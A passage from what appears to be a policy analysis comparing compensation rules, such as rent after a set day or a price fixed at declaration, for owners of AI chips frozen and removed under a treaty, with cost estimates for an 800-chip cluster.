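The third choice is to *fix the price at the declaration date*. A company declaring its chips would know that day that it would get $25 million for them at removal. After 120 days, this would cost the government about $1.6 million more than paying the market value. A fixed price rewards owners for declaring early when prices are falling, but they might wait for a better price when prices are rising, as rents did for much of 2026. The offer should therefore close on the declaration deadline. The agency should also test each chip before paying, or owners will declare broken ones. It should exclude chips bought after the treaty was signed, or traders will buy old stock to sell to the state. A fixed price does not help a company that runs out of cash during the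 freeze.

| Rule | Extra cost for 800 chips over 120 days | Effect on the owner | Effect on the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment before removal | None, unless a court finds a taking | Rewards hiding chips | Little reason to hurry |
| Rent after Day 60 | $3.16 million | Limits the unpaid loss | Pays for each day of delay |
| Price fixed at declaration | About $1.6 million | Rewards early declaration if prices are falling | Bears the fall in value |

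Different compensation rules suit different levels of freeze. A fixed price suits a transfer freeze, in which the owner mainly loses the chance to sell early. In a full shutdown, the owner should receive rent after a set day and the market value at removal. Combining rent with the declaration price would compensate the owner twice for the value the chips lose as they age. For a small company with one cluster and a bank loan, 60 days without income may be too long, so the statute could start such a company's rent on Day 30. The earlier start would add $1.58 million for a cluster of 800 chips, but only about $47,000 for a start-up with 24.
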